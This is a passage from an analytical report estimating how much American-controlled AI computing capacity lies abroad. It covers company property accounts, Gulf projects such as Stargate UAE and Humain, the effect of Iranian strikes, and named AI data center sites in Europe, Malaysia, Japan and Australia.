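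Older property usually also makes the accounts overstate how much of a company's newest equipment is abroad. At Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, the foreign share of recent growth is lower than the foreign share of the property they started with, which suggests that they built a larger share abroad in earlier years than they do now. Amazon shows the same pattern over two years, since 29% of its assets were abroad at the end of 2023 and only 24% of the growth since then was. Alphabet is the exception. Its recent growth was slightly more foreign than its older property, so its accounts may even understate how much of its newest equipment is abroad.

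Much of the property isn't computing equipment. Servers and networking equipment made up 32% of Amazon's property at cost at the end of 2025 and 42% of Meta's, and not all of those servers hold AI chips. Buildings, land and, in Amazon's case, warehouse machinery make up much of the rest, and their location affects the share of a company's property that is abroad. Amazon's warehouses lower its foreign share, as shown above, while foreign offices raise a company's share.

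The accounts overstate the foreign share of compute, because early AI chips were more likely than recent ones to go abroad, and book values give older chips too much weight. Depreciation lowers the foreign share, but not by enough to correct this. Meta (2025) writes certain servers off over 5.5 years, so if the write-off is even, a server that cost $100 two years ago is now worth about $64 in its books. At the rate of improvement given earlier, $100 of new chips has 2.2 times the performance of $100 of two-year-old chips. If the old server has 100 units of compute, it has about 1.6 units per dollar of book value, while a new server has 2.2. The books therefore give the old server about 1.4 times the weight it should have.

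Unfinished sites have the opposite effect if they are mostly in the United States, because they make a company look more American than its working chips are. Companies record construction as they pay for it, long before any chips run at the site. Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025 and Amazon had $71.7 billion, enough to change either company's foreign share by several percentage points.

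Companies' accounts leave out leases that have not begun. A company records a leased building only when the landlord makes it available, not when the two sign the contract. A data center that opens in 2028 may be absent from a 2026 report even though the tenant has committed to 15 years of rent. This hardly affects estimates of where today's chips are, since these buildings hold none yet. But it hides part of where future chips will go, and could make the foreign share look too high or too low, depending on which countries the new buildings are in.

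The companies' accounts are consistent with the chip records but don't confirm them. The four companies other than Microsoft have 23.8% of their assets abroad. If AI hardware makes up a third of their total assets by value and 13% of it is abroad, then (23.8 − 13/3) / (2/3), or about 29%, of their other assets must be abroad. That is believable for ordinary servers, offices and warehouses. But if 20% of the AI hardware were abroad, the figure for the other assets would be 26%, which is just as believable.

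The accounts make a high foreign share unlikely. More than 24% of these four companies' AI hardware could be abroad only if it were more concentrated abroad than their other assets, and the comparison with Synergy's count suggests it is less so. Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, could be the exception, with 37% of its assets abroad under its own unusual classification. Including that figure at face value raises the limit for the five companies to 28%. The remaining American owners, such as CoreWeave and xAI, hold only about a ninth of American-controlled compute, too little to change the total much.

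## How much is in the Gulf, and what has the war with Iran changed?

Companies and governments have announced about 12.6 GW of AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The chips known to be running there draw about 43 MW, or about 0.3% of that. American companies own, or probably will own, about 2% of the announced total, because Gulf companies seem likely to buy most of the chips. The region has been at war since February 2026. Iran has hit Amazon's data centers in two countries and named the Gulf's best-known AI project as a target.

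Company accounts don't single out the Gulf, which leaves counting one project at a time.

### Three sizes for one project

Reports on Stargate UAE use three easily confused figures: 5 GW for the whole campus, 1 GW for OpenAI's cluster on it, and 200 MW for the cluster's first phase. The first phase consists of two 100 MW buildings. Only these are far along, and they make up 4% of the campus's 5 GW.

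The full campus would be about a third as large as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database combined, which have 15.7 GW between them. Stargate UAE alone would be nearly as large as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is now, which Epoch AI counts as the largest AI data center in the world, with 1,246 MW of IT power. The campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

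Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Stargate UAE's landlord and its host government are therefore nearly the same party. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers puts up the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*.

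The campus may not keep the Stargate name. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), Al Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of a September 2026 Bloomberg report, says it has reportedly stopped using the name for the first phase. OpenAI has also scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad.

### How many chips, and whose

The earlier estimate of 100,000 chips for the first phase matches the number in Merit Street Media's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates the phase at 253,000 H100-equivalents, counting the 200 MW as IT power.

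Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt will hold 2.02 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.25 million if all the chips were GB300s. The first 200 MW works out at about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the remaining 800 MW at about 2,210, presumably because Epoch AI expects newer chips in the later buildings. If builders filled the rest of the 5 GW campus at the higher rate, it would hold nearly 11 million H100-equivalents. The earlier range of 4.5 to 6.25 million assumed GB300s throughout, but those chips will be old by the time the campus is full.

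Most of the money goes into the chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, and Reuters uses $30 billion. A table from the events company Informa Connect gives only $8–10 billion, which would roughly cover the buildings without chips. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) gives an estimate of about $11 million per megawatt to build data centers in the UAE, or $11 billion for 1 GW. That leaves about 70% of Epoch AI's total for computing equipment, and whoever buys it makes by far the largest investment in the project.

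That buyer is probably G42. Epoch AI lists it as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The Commerce Department promised to reserve the campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, but an Emirati company could still own every chip because the promise only limits who may use them. If G42 is the owner, Stargate UAE falls outside the main definition of American-controlled compute. Counting by operator instead would add 253,000 H100-equivalents when the first phase opens, or about 8% of the roughly 3 million that American companies own abroad. The full gigawatt would add about two thirds of that 3 million.

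Export licences give some evidence on how the chips will be divided. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Washington authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, only a third of what the first phase needs. The rest could come from later licences to G42, or from an American company such as Oracle bringing its own. Epoch AI cites reported agreements that let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, but it doesn't say how many each would own.

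The quota would matter more for the later phases. At 100,000 chips a year, filling a gigawatt with GB300s would take five years. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, which would require chips that each draw more power, a larger quota, or no quota. The quota may already be close to gone, since Al Eqtisadiah reports that the Trump administration eased its rules this year so that certain companies, including G42, can buy advanced chips without asking for approval each time. This makes G42 more likely to own the chips, because it removes the main reason for an American partner to buy them.

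Ownership of the other 4 GW is undecided. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and others. Google and Microsoft normally own the chips they run, so a large deal with either could put more American-owned compute in Abu Dhabi than Stargate UAE will.

### Was the first phase running by December 2026?

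The site was probably not operating at the start of the month, though it may have been close. In its entry as updated on 18 November, Epoch AI lists the site as under construction, with 0 MW of current power, and projects that both buildings will be operating around 1 December.

Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, when the two buildings were partly up, so neither the current figure of zero nor the projection is based on recent imagery. The forecast relies on a comparison with another Khazna building, a 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman. S&P Global (2025) described the Ajman building as 20 halls of 5 MW each, due in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI says it has slipped by more than a year and is now due in December. In the image, the Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects the two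 sites to finish together. Another delay at Ajman would suggest that the Abu Dhabi site may also be late.

The builders' own target for opening the first phase has slipped by a few months. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, promised it for the third quarter of 2026. By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the opening before the end of the year, and in September Khazna said it would be in the fourth quarter.

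The most specific account of progress comes from Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He said in August that both buildings were enclosed, with equipment on the roofs and installation under way inside, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers this year. Jasmin is selling that space, so he has reason to sound confident. Even if he is right, handover only means that a tenant can use the space. Installing and testing tens of thousands of chips takes time, so Khazna could meet its target with few of them running.

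The full gigawatt is further off. G42 said in October 2025 that it would take three years. A year later the credit rating agency S&P still expected it "over the next three years", so either the date has moved to 2029 or S&P repeated an old estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028 is earlier than both, but it assumes that builders started eight more 100 MW buildings from about December 2025, two months before the war began. Epoch's satellite images stop just before December, so they can't confirm that this work started.

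### What Iran hit and what it threatened

Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March 2026 these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon said drones hit both UAE sites directly, damaging their structures and disrupting their power.

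Iran and the United States signed a 14-point deal on 17 June, but the fighting resumed. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran announced that it had fired missiles at them. One of these may be the site already damaged in March, so the total number of damaged Amazon data centers is four or five. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the first attacks.

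Amazon does not publish how many AI chips it keeps in the Gulf, so outsiders cannot know how much AI compute the attacks disabled. It was probably not much, because the US government allowed few advanced chips into the region before 2025. But the disruption shows how slowly a large cloud company recovers when several of its sites in one region go offline.

Stargate UAE has not been hit so far. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has come under attack during the war. Missiles aimed at the base could also hit the data center.

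Khazna says that all its own data centers kept running throughout. But four or five strikes on one company are weak evidence that Iran targets American-owned buildings and spares Emirati ones. The April video threatened a site whose buildings, and probably chips, belong to G42, so an American name on the project may be enough to make it a target.

### From one campus to many sites

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the attacks started. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising it. Four of them said the 5 GW would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Two said the first phase would go ahead as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attacks, and that the rest would probably go to several other locations.

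Officials are considering putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast, far from the present site. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, extra backup for power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete.

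G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI spoke of "good progress". These replies don't necessarily contradict Reuters' sources, since the first phase can be on schedule while planners redraw everything after it. The sources were anonymous, but they included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and they agreed on the main point. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates. Dispersal seems likely but is undecided.

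Spreading the chips across several sites around the country, if it happens, will probably slow the project, because the UAE would have to arrange a power connection, cooling and defences for each site. The system would be harder to knock out with one attack, but less useful for training a single large model, because the chips in a training run exchange results constantly and do so most easily when they are close together. Answering users' requests (inference) would suffer much less.

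An Emirati company already wants to build a 200 MW campus at Al Ain airport with hardened halls underground, according to Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين*. Its computers would use 160 to 170 MW of that power. The company hopes to start operating the campus in 2028 but has not yet signed a binding contract with a customer or begun construction.

Investors disagree about how much the war matters. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build data centers and supply the power, but that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers the largest projects risk becoming expensive buildings without servers. An adviser to data center operators in the region said local investors remained keen, while some foreign ones preferred to wait. Khazna reports no drop in demand, though it would have reason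 not to disclose one. In April, Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the sea, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Still, in July the Abu Dhabi investor MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds for AI deals ever.

### Saudi Arabia's six gigawatts

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity in the kingdom. That is more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus, but less of it is under way. S&P expects Humain's projects to reach at most 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.0 to 6.6 GW in 2034.

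Humain began by building two 100 MW sites, in Riyadh and Dammam. Subramani (2025), in *Humain kicks off two 100MW AI campuses in Saudi Arabia*, reported that the first phase was due in the second quarter of 2026, while RCR Wireless reported an earlier start in *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Humain told Bloomberg in September that its plans were on schedule despite the war, but did not say that either site had opened. S&P thinks Saudi Arabia's new capacity will probably come only later in the decade.

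The first batch of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would need about 36 MW at 2 kW each, less than a fifth of the two sites' capacity. Humain also has a $10 billion deal with AMD.

Raising the money is a problem too. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from outside investors. At S&P's figure of $13 million per megawatt for Saudi Arabia, that would pay for about 190 MW of data center buildings, without chips. Humain can also borrow and has the sovereign wealth fund's backing, but 6 GW of buildings alone would cost about $78 billion.

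xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would be Humain's largest American customer. The two signed a framework agreement for a data center of more than 500 MW, xAI's first big site outside the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Framework agreements usually leave the binding terms to later contracts, which will determine whether Humain or xAI owns the chips. Amazon has promised up to 50 MW for its first AI zone in Saudi Arabia by 2028.

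Humain was already selling some computing in 2025. With Groq, an American company that makes chips for inference, it hosted what the two called the world's largest inference hub. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* quotes Humain's chief executive saying that customers had taken all its existing capacity and everything under construction. The claim shows demand, but it doesn't include the number of megawatts sold.

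### What American companies own there today

Microsoft is the only American company that has published a count of its chips in the Gulf. Under licences from the Biden administration, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (the H100's predecessor) in the UAE. In September 2025 it received permission to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

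Microsoft's 81,900 A100-equivalents come to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, because an A100 performs slightly less than a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The total is lower if Microsoft used the export-control scale, which overstates the GB300's performance. Even 26,000 is under 1% of the AI compute that American companies own abroad. The chips would draw roughly 25 MW if all of them have arrived. Humain's first order would come to about 45,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are GB300s.

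Microsoft is adding more capacity in the Gulf. Khazna is to supply Microsoft and G42 with another 200 MW in the UAE, and the first of it is due to come online before the end of 2026, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft G42 announce 200 megawatt UAE data center expansion*. This is separate from Stargate UAE's 200 MW but may partly overlap with the capacity of the Ajman building. Microsoft will probably own the chips it uses in the expansion. It has also said that it would open a new cloud region in Saudi Arabia in November 2026, and it will be the main tenant of a data center that the Emirati telecom company du is building for about 2 billion dirhams ($545 million).

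Despite the attacks, Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion by 2030 on the Gulf's digital resilience, Warner (2026) reported in September in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*. Part of that may be money it had already promised the UAE. Even if all $10 billion went into AI data centers, it would buy about 260 MW at Epoch AI's cost for Stargate UAE, which is about $38 million per megawatt including chips.

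Gulf companies also run their own AI chips. Du has a 5.1 MW cluster of about 4,000 GPUs in Dubai and a newer one of more than 13 MW, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). Du also plans an AI park of up to 1 GW. The two existing clusters are small even compared with the UAE's ordinary data centers, which have more than 400 MW of rental capacity in operation.

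The table puts the projects together, in megawatts.

| Project | Owner of the chips | Running | Under construction | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licensed chips, UAE | American | about 25 | | |
| Microsoft and G42 expansion, UAE | American, probably | | 200 | |
| Amazon's AI zone, Saudi Arabia | American | | | 50 |
| Stargate UAE | G42, probably | | 200 | 800 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Open | | | 4,000 |
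| Khazna's Ajman building, UAE | Open | | 100 | |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain, mostly | | 200 | 5,800 |
| Du's clusters, Dubai | Emirati, probably | about 18 | | |
| Du's AI park, Dubai | Open | | | 1,000 |
| Al Ain campus, UAE | Open | | | 200 |
| Total | | about 43 | 700 | 11,850 |

Humain's row counts the Riyadh and Dammam sites as under construction because their opening is unconfirmed. Its announced capacity includes the xAI site. The table leaves out Humain's hub with Groq and any AI chips that Amazon, Microsoft and others keep in their ordinary cloud regions, because the companies don't publish figures for them. If the missing chips drew ten times as much power as the ones listed, less than 4% of the announced total would be running.

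## How much is in Europe, Japan and other countries?

Six named AI sites now running in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region can together draw about 630 MW. There is good evidence that an American company owns the chips at only one of them, a 42 MW building in southern Norway. The largest, in Malaysia, has three quarters of the power, and the owner of its chips is unknown. Chip records suggest that American companies own roughly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad, so most of those chips must be at sites with no public record, probably in ordinary cloud regions. Asia outside China probably has somewhat more of them than Europe (about 60% likely).

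### Hyperscale capacity of every kind

Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) covers the large data centers of 21 cloud and internet companies, some of them Chinese. In the third quarter of 2025, 55% of their operating capacity was in the United States, up from 52% three years earlier. Before that, when these companies had 700 large data centers rather than the 1,297 they had in 2025, the American share was 49% and falling by about one percentage point a year, according to the trade publication The Tech Capital. Synergy links the recovery to AI.

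Europe and China each had about a third of the hyperscale data center capacity outside the United States at the end of 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*. That is about 15% of the world total each, which leaves another 15% for all other countries, including Japan, India, Canada and Brazil.

Synergy Research Group's latest ranking, *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), lists the 20 cities, states and provinces that hold 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, and 15 of them are in the United States. Dublin is the only European market in the top 20. The other four are in the Asia-Pacific region, and at least three of those are Chinese (Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong). Tokyo and Sydney dropped out over the past year.

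Tokyo and Sydney may well have grown even though they dropped out of the top 20 markets. Worldwide hyperscale capacity rose 36% in a year and capacity in Texas rose 71%, so a city that grew 20% would have lost share. The next 20 markets have 19% of the world's capacity, or about 1% each. Tokyo and Sydney probably have 1% or slightly more each, because they only just left the top 20. Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia are among the fastest-growing markets.

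These figures group data centers by location, not owner. The American share by owner is much larger, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone have 57% of the capacity, and Meta, Oracle, Apple and CoreWeave are also among the ten largest companies. If American companies own 80% of the total, including nearly everything in the United States, then their capacity abroad is 25% of the total, or 31% of what they own. That is close to the 29% derived from company accounts for assets other than AI hardware, and more than twice the 13% estimated for AI chips.

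A large cloud market is therefore weak evidence of many AI chips. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn against treating a general cloud region as a large accelerator cluster, because outsiders cannot tell from a region's existence how many accelerators it has. Information about individual sites is better evidence of AI compute.

### Europe

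Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from analysts' estimates of 6–7% for early 2025, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the scenario project Europe 2031. Its database of AI data centers of at least 10 MW implies about 2 GW of capacity in Europe by the end of 2026. Country figures in MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026) add up to about 10 GW of working data centers of all kinds across 14 European countries, so AI sites make up roughly a fifth of the total.

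By Europe 2031's count, most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries, so Dublin's place in the top 20 mostly reflects ordinary cloud services, such as storage and web hosting. The count could miss many accelerators in Irish cloud data centers because it leaves out general-purpose sites, though Europe 2031 expects those sites to hold little AI capacity.

The one site with good evidence of American ownership is at Øvrebø, near Norway's southern tip. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) estimates it at 51,000 H100-equivalents and 42 MW of IT power, assuming that CoreWeave rents the whole building. CoreWeave owns the chips, and Bulk Infrastructure, a Norwegian data center company, provides the building. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, lists the chips as 20,096 Nvidia B200s, which are one generation newer than the H100. Satellite images showed a finished building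 in July 2025, matching the companies' schedule. OpenAI may be the user, but Epoch AI calls this speculative.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) lists the British neocloud Nscale as the likely owner of the chips at Narvik, in northern Norway, and Microsoft as the likely user. No building was running in a July 2026 satellite image of the site, but Epoch AI expects two to be fully operational by the end of the year, with 92 MW and 265,000 H100-equivalents.

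The chip estimate for Narvik looks high. It implies about 2,900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than twice the figure for a site full of GB300s, so it must be based on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Nscale doesn't expect Rubin chips at its site in Portugal until late 2027. With GB300s, the first two buildings at Narvik would hold closer to 115,000 H100-equivalents. Nscale's *AI Infrastructure* gives a design capacity of 230 MW for Narvik, with plans for another 290 MW. The company also has 30 MW running at Glomfjord, farther south, and could double that.

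Portugal has the same arrangement at a site that is already running. Start Campus, a Portuguese developer, owns the land and buildings at Sines, on the coast south of Lisbon. Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) puts the first building at 33 MW and 32,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with the 12,600 Blackwell Ultra chips (the generation of the GB300) that Nscale reports there. In May, Nscale (2026) announced more than 66,000 Rubin chips for a second building of 200 MW, starting in late 2027. Microsoft will use both buildings to serve its customers, according to Laxmidas's *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (2026).

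Epoch AI projects 233 MW and 472,000 H100-equivalents at Sines in the third quarter of 2027. Full operation in 2028 seems more likely, because Start Campus told the trade magazine Capacity that it would finish the second building by the end of 2027, and Nscale's chips arrive from late that year. The projection adds 440,000 H100-equivalents for about 66,000 Rubin chips, which is 6.7 per chip and 2,200 per megawatt. Epoch AI's figure for the later buildings of Stargate UAE is almost the same, so it probably assumes Rubin chips there too.

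The Sines campus is due to reach 1.2 GW across six buildings in 2030. Microsoft has not so far committed to using all of it. In the first two buildings, Microsoft rents from Nscale, which in turn rents from Start Campus.

American companies own data centers in Sweden and Finland as well as renting them. The investment firm EQT reports that Microsoft promised $3.2 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure in Sweden and that Google pledged another €1 billion for its Finnish campus. At Epoch AI's figure of about $38 million per megawatt, including chips, Microsoft's money would buy at most 84 MW and Google's at most about 30 MW. The actual amounts are probably lower because part of the money goes to ordinary cloud equipment. In Finland, the Dutch neocloud Nebius will operate a 310 MW campus for the developer Polarnode, according to Datacenter Forum's *Nordic datacenter News*. Nebius rents computing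 to American companies elsewhere, so they could end up using some of this campus without owning it. The Chinese-founded TikTok is also investing another €1 billion in Finland.

Britain, Germany and France matter more for future AI capacity than for current capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW of AI capacity in Europe by 2031, with 37% in France (nearly 8 GW) and 9% each in Norway and Germany. Britain and Germany each have at least one planned site of more than 500 MW. The forecast assumes developers will build most of what they have announced. It also sorts projects by location, so it doesn't show how much of France's capacity would be American-owned chips.

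Oracle's accounts suggest that its AI capacity in Britain and Germany is modest so far. Its $3.9 billion of assets in Britain would pay for about 100 MW of AI data centers at Epoch AI's cost estimate, and its $2.4 billion in Germany for about 60 MW. These assets include offices and ordinary servers, so the real AI capacity is probably much smaller.

The named European sites that are running, in Norway and Portugal, draw 105 MW. Narvik would raise that to almost 200 MW, about a tenth of the 2 GW of AI capacity that Europe 2031 estimates for Europe. The rest is at other sites, and American cloud companies probably own much of it.

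### OpenAI's projects abroad

OpenAI has announced several foreign projects, mostly under the Stargate name. The Norwegian one is now likely to serve Microsoft. OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker launched it in 2025 as a "sovereign AI gigafactory" (Datacenter Forum, *OpenAI, Nscale & Aker Launch "Stargate Norway"*). Data Center Map's *Stargate Norway* still lists OpenAI as the tenant, with Nscale and Aker as joint owners who would put about $1 billion into a first phase of 20 MW.

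The project has since grown from a first phase of 20 MW to the 92 MW that Epoch AI expects by the end of 2026. OpenAI may still benefit indirectly, because Microsoft supplies part of OpenAI's computing and could run OpenAI's work at Narvik. The change of tenant doesn't affect a count of American-controlled compute, because Narvik counts as American by customer and British by owner under either tenant.

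The outcome is less clear in Britain and India, where OpenAI's reported cutback of its foreign Stargate plans could mean a smaller project, a delay or a cancellation. Neither plan should count as running capacity until there is evidence of a building with power and chips. Of OpenAI's foreign projects, the one in Abu Dhabi is closest to its original form.

The only running site described here that OpenAI may be using now is CoreWeave's building in Norway, and the evidence for that is weak. OpenAI's announcements are therefore a poor guide to how much AI compute Americans use abroad. Microsoft was not publicly associated with Narvik or Sines at the start, but it has become the main American customer at both.

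### Malaysia

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes what appears to be the largest AI site outside the United States and China with a published estimate. DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, runs the site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI estimates its size at 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents, and its cost at $17.9 billion. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth largest AI data center in the world by compute, has 769,000 H100-equivalents.

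About half of the Malaysian figure is an assumption. Six buildings were running by January 2026, with 240 MW and 282,000 H100-equivalents. DayOne's report of 390 MW "in service" across Johor at the end of that month, mostly at Nusajaya, supports this part of the figure. Four more buildings were almost complete in satellite images from the spring. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to fill them, so it counted them as operating from 2 October. No later image has confirmed this.

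The site had 50 MW at the end of 2024, so if the October estimate is right, DayOne added about 420 MW in 21 months. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the buildings that opened in 2026 would hold about 220,000 B300 chips. That is more than twice as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE is due to hold, though the site attracted far less public attention.

Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user. DayOne may only rent out space and power to tenants who bring their own chips, which is called colocation. For the same reason, the names of data center companies in Johor are weak evidence of who owns the chips there. Fortune (2025) lists Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle among the investors in Johor, along with the American company Equinix, NTT Data from Japan and GDS from China. Equinix and GDS are mainly landlords, and either could host American-owned or Chinese-owned chips.

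Chinese companies are important customers in Johor. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Microsoft are spending billions of dollars on facilities there. ChinaTalk estimates that foreign rentals supply a fifth of China's AI compute. If the chips inside China are about 10% of a world stock of 32 million H100-equivalents, those rentals come to roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Nusajaya would account for nearly three quarters of that if Chinese companies rented all of it, though nothing published shows that they do.

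The chips could belong to an American cloud company, a Singaporean or Malaysian firm, or a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. Who owns them would change the total for American-owned compute abroad by up to 584,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the 3 million estimated earlier.

The November 2026 licence rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, which makes new American-owned chips in Malaysia more likely. It does not change who owns the chips already there.

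### Japan, India and smaller hosts

Japan has a big cloud market, but few AI sites there have published figures. The best documented is ABCI 3.0, a government-funded cluster that opened to outside users in January 2025. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same 8-bit speed, so the cluster equals about 6,100 H100s, or an eighth of the compute in CoreWeave's building in Norway. Japan's better-known supercomputer, Fugaku, uses ordinary processors, so it adds little to a count of AI chips.

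American cloud companies have accelerators in Japan, but their accounts give a rough upper limit only for Oracle. Its $3.2 billion of assets there would pay for about 84 MW of AI capacity if it held nothing else in the country. Europe 2031 mentions Japanese plans for sites in the hundreds of megawatts, and similar plans in Australia and Malaysia.

Europe 2031 lists three announced projects in India, of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW. The largest is three times the size of OpenAI's Stargate UAE cluster. As with the Gulf, announced capacity is a poor guide to who will own the chips.

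South Korea has announced projects of 3 GW and 1 GW, Canada of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW, and Brazil of 1.5 GW and 1 GW. Canada's existing capacity is small. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 9.3 GW of AI-oriented data centers in North America in 2024, of which 9.2 GW were in the United States. That leaves about 0.1 GW for Canada and Mexico together.

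Australia has one documented site, which the neocloud Firmus opened in Melbourne, probably in August 2026. It has 41 MW of power and 18,400 GB300s, which Epoch AI counts as 46,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the opening date from satellite images, which showed that by May the site had enough cooling equipment for all the announced chips. The site's users are not public. Singapore's government has committed S$270 million to expand its national supercomputing centre and related training, far less than the $17.9 billion cost of the site in nearby Johor.

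### American-owned, American-rented and local

The named sites fall into three groups, according to who owns the chips and who uses them.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Chip user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Øvrebø, Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | CoreWeave (American) | Possibly OpenAI | Running since July 2025 |
| Sines, first building, Portugal | 33 MW | 32,000 | Nscale (British) | Microsoft | Running |
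| Sines, second building, Portugal | 200 MW | 440,000 | Nscale | Microsoft | Due from late 2027 |
| Narvik, Norway | 92 MW | 115,000 to 265,000 | Nscale, probably | Microsoft, probably | Due at the end of 2026 |
| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW | Unknown | Nscale, probably | Unknown | Running |
| Firmus, Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW | 46,000 | Firmus | Unknown | Running since August 2026, by estimate |
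| ABCI 3.0, Japan | About 9 MW | 6,100 | Japanese public institute | Researchers and companies | Running since January 2025 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Running, with half confirmed |

The power figure for ABCI 3.0 is an estimate that assumes 1.4 kW per chip, the same as an H100 cluster of similar age in Epoch AI's data.

The British company Nscale's sites for Microsoft are the clearest examples of allied-owned compute that an American company rents. They could hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and about 740,000 once Nscale finishes the second building at Sines. Counting compute by who rents it instead of who owns it would therefore add about a tenth to the 3 million H100-equivalents that Americans own abroad today, and eventually about a quarter.

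Allied companies also own chips in the United States, which affects the estimate of the offshore share. Epoch AI's data include a Nebius site in New Jersey with 22,500 B300 chips (about 57,000 H100-equivalents) that Microsoft probably uses. Nscale plans a campus in West Virginia, with a first phase of 1.35 GW due by early 2028. If Nscale fills that phase with Rubin chips that it owns, the site would hold about 3 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as all American companies now own abroad. The earlier guess that foreigners own 3% of the AI compute in the United States would then be too low, although the total stock will have grown a great deal by 2028.

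Local public clusters are the smallest group by capacity. In the survey by Richardson and colleagues, nearly all the foreign projects described in reports as supercomputers were public or public-private partnerships, while ordinary data centers were mostly private. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that industry's share of AI computing power worldwide rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A national cluster like ABCI 3.0 is important to Japanese researchers, but leaving it out would not change any figure here.

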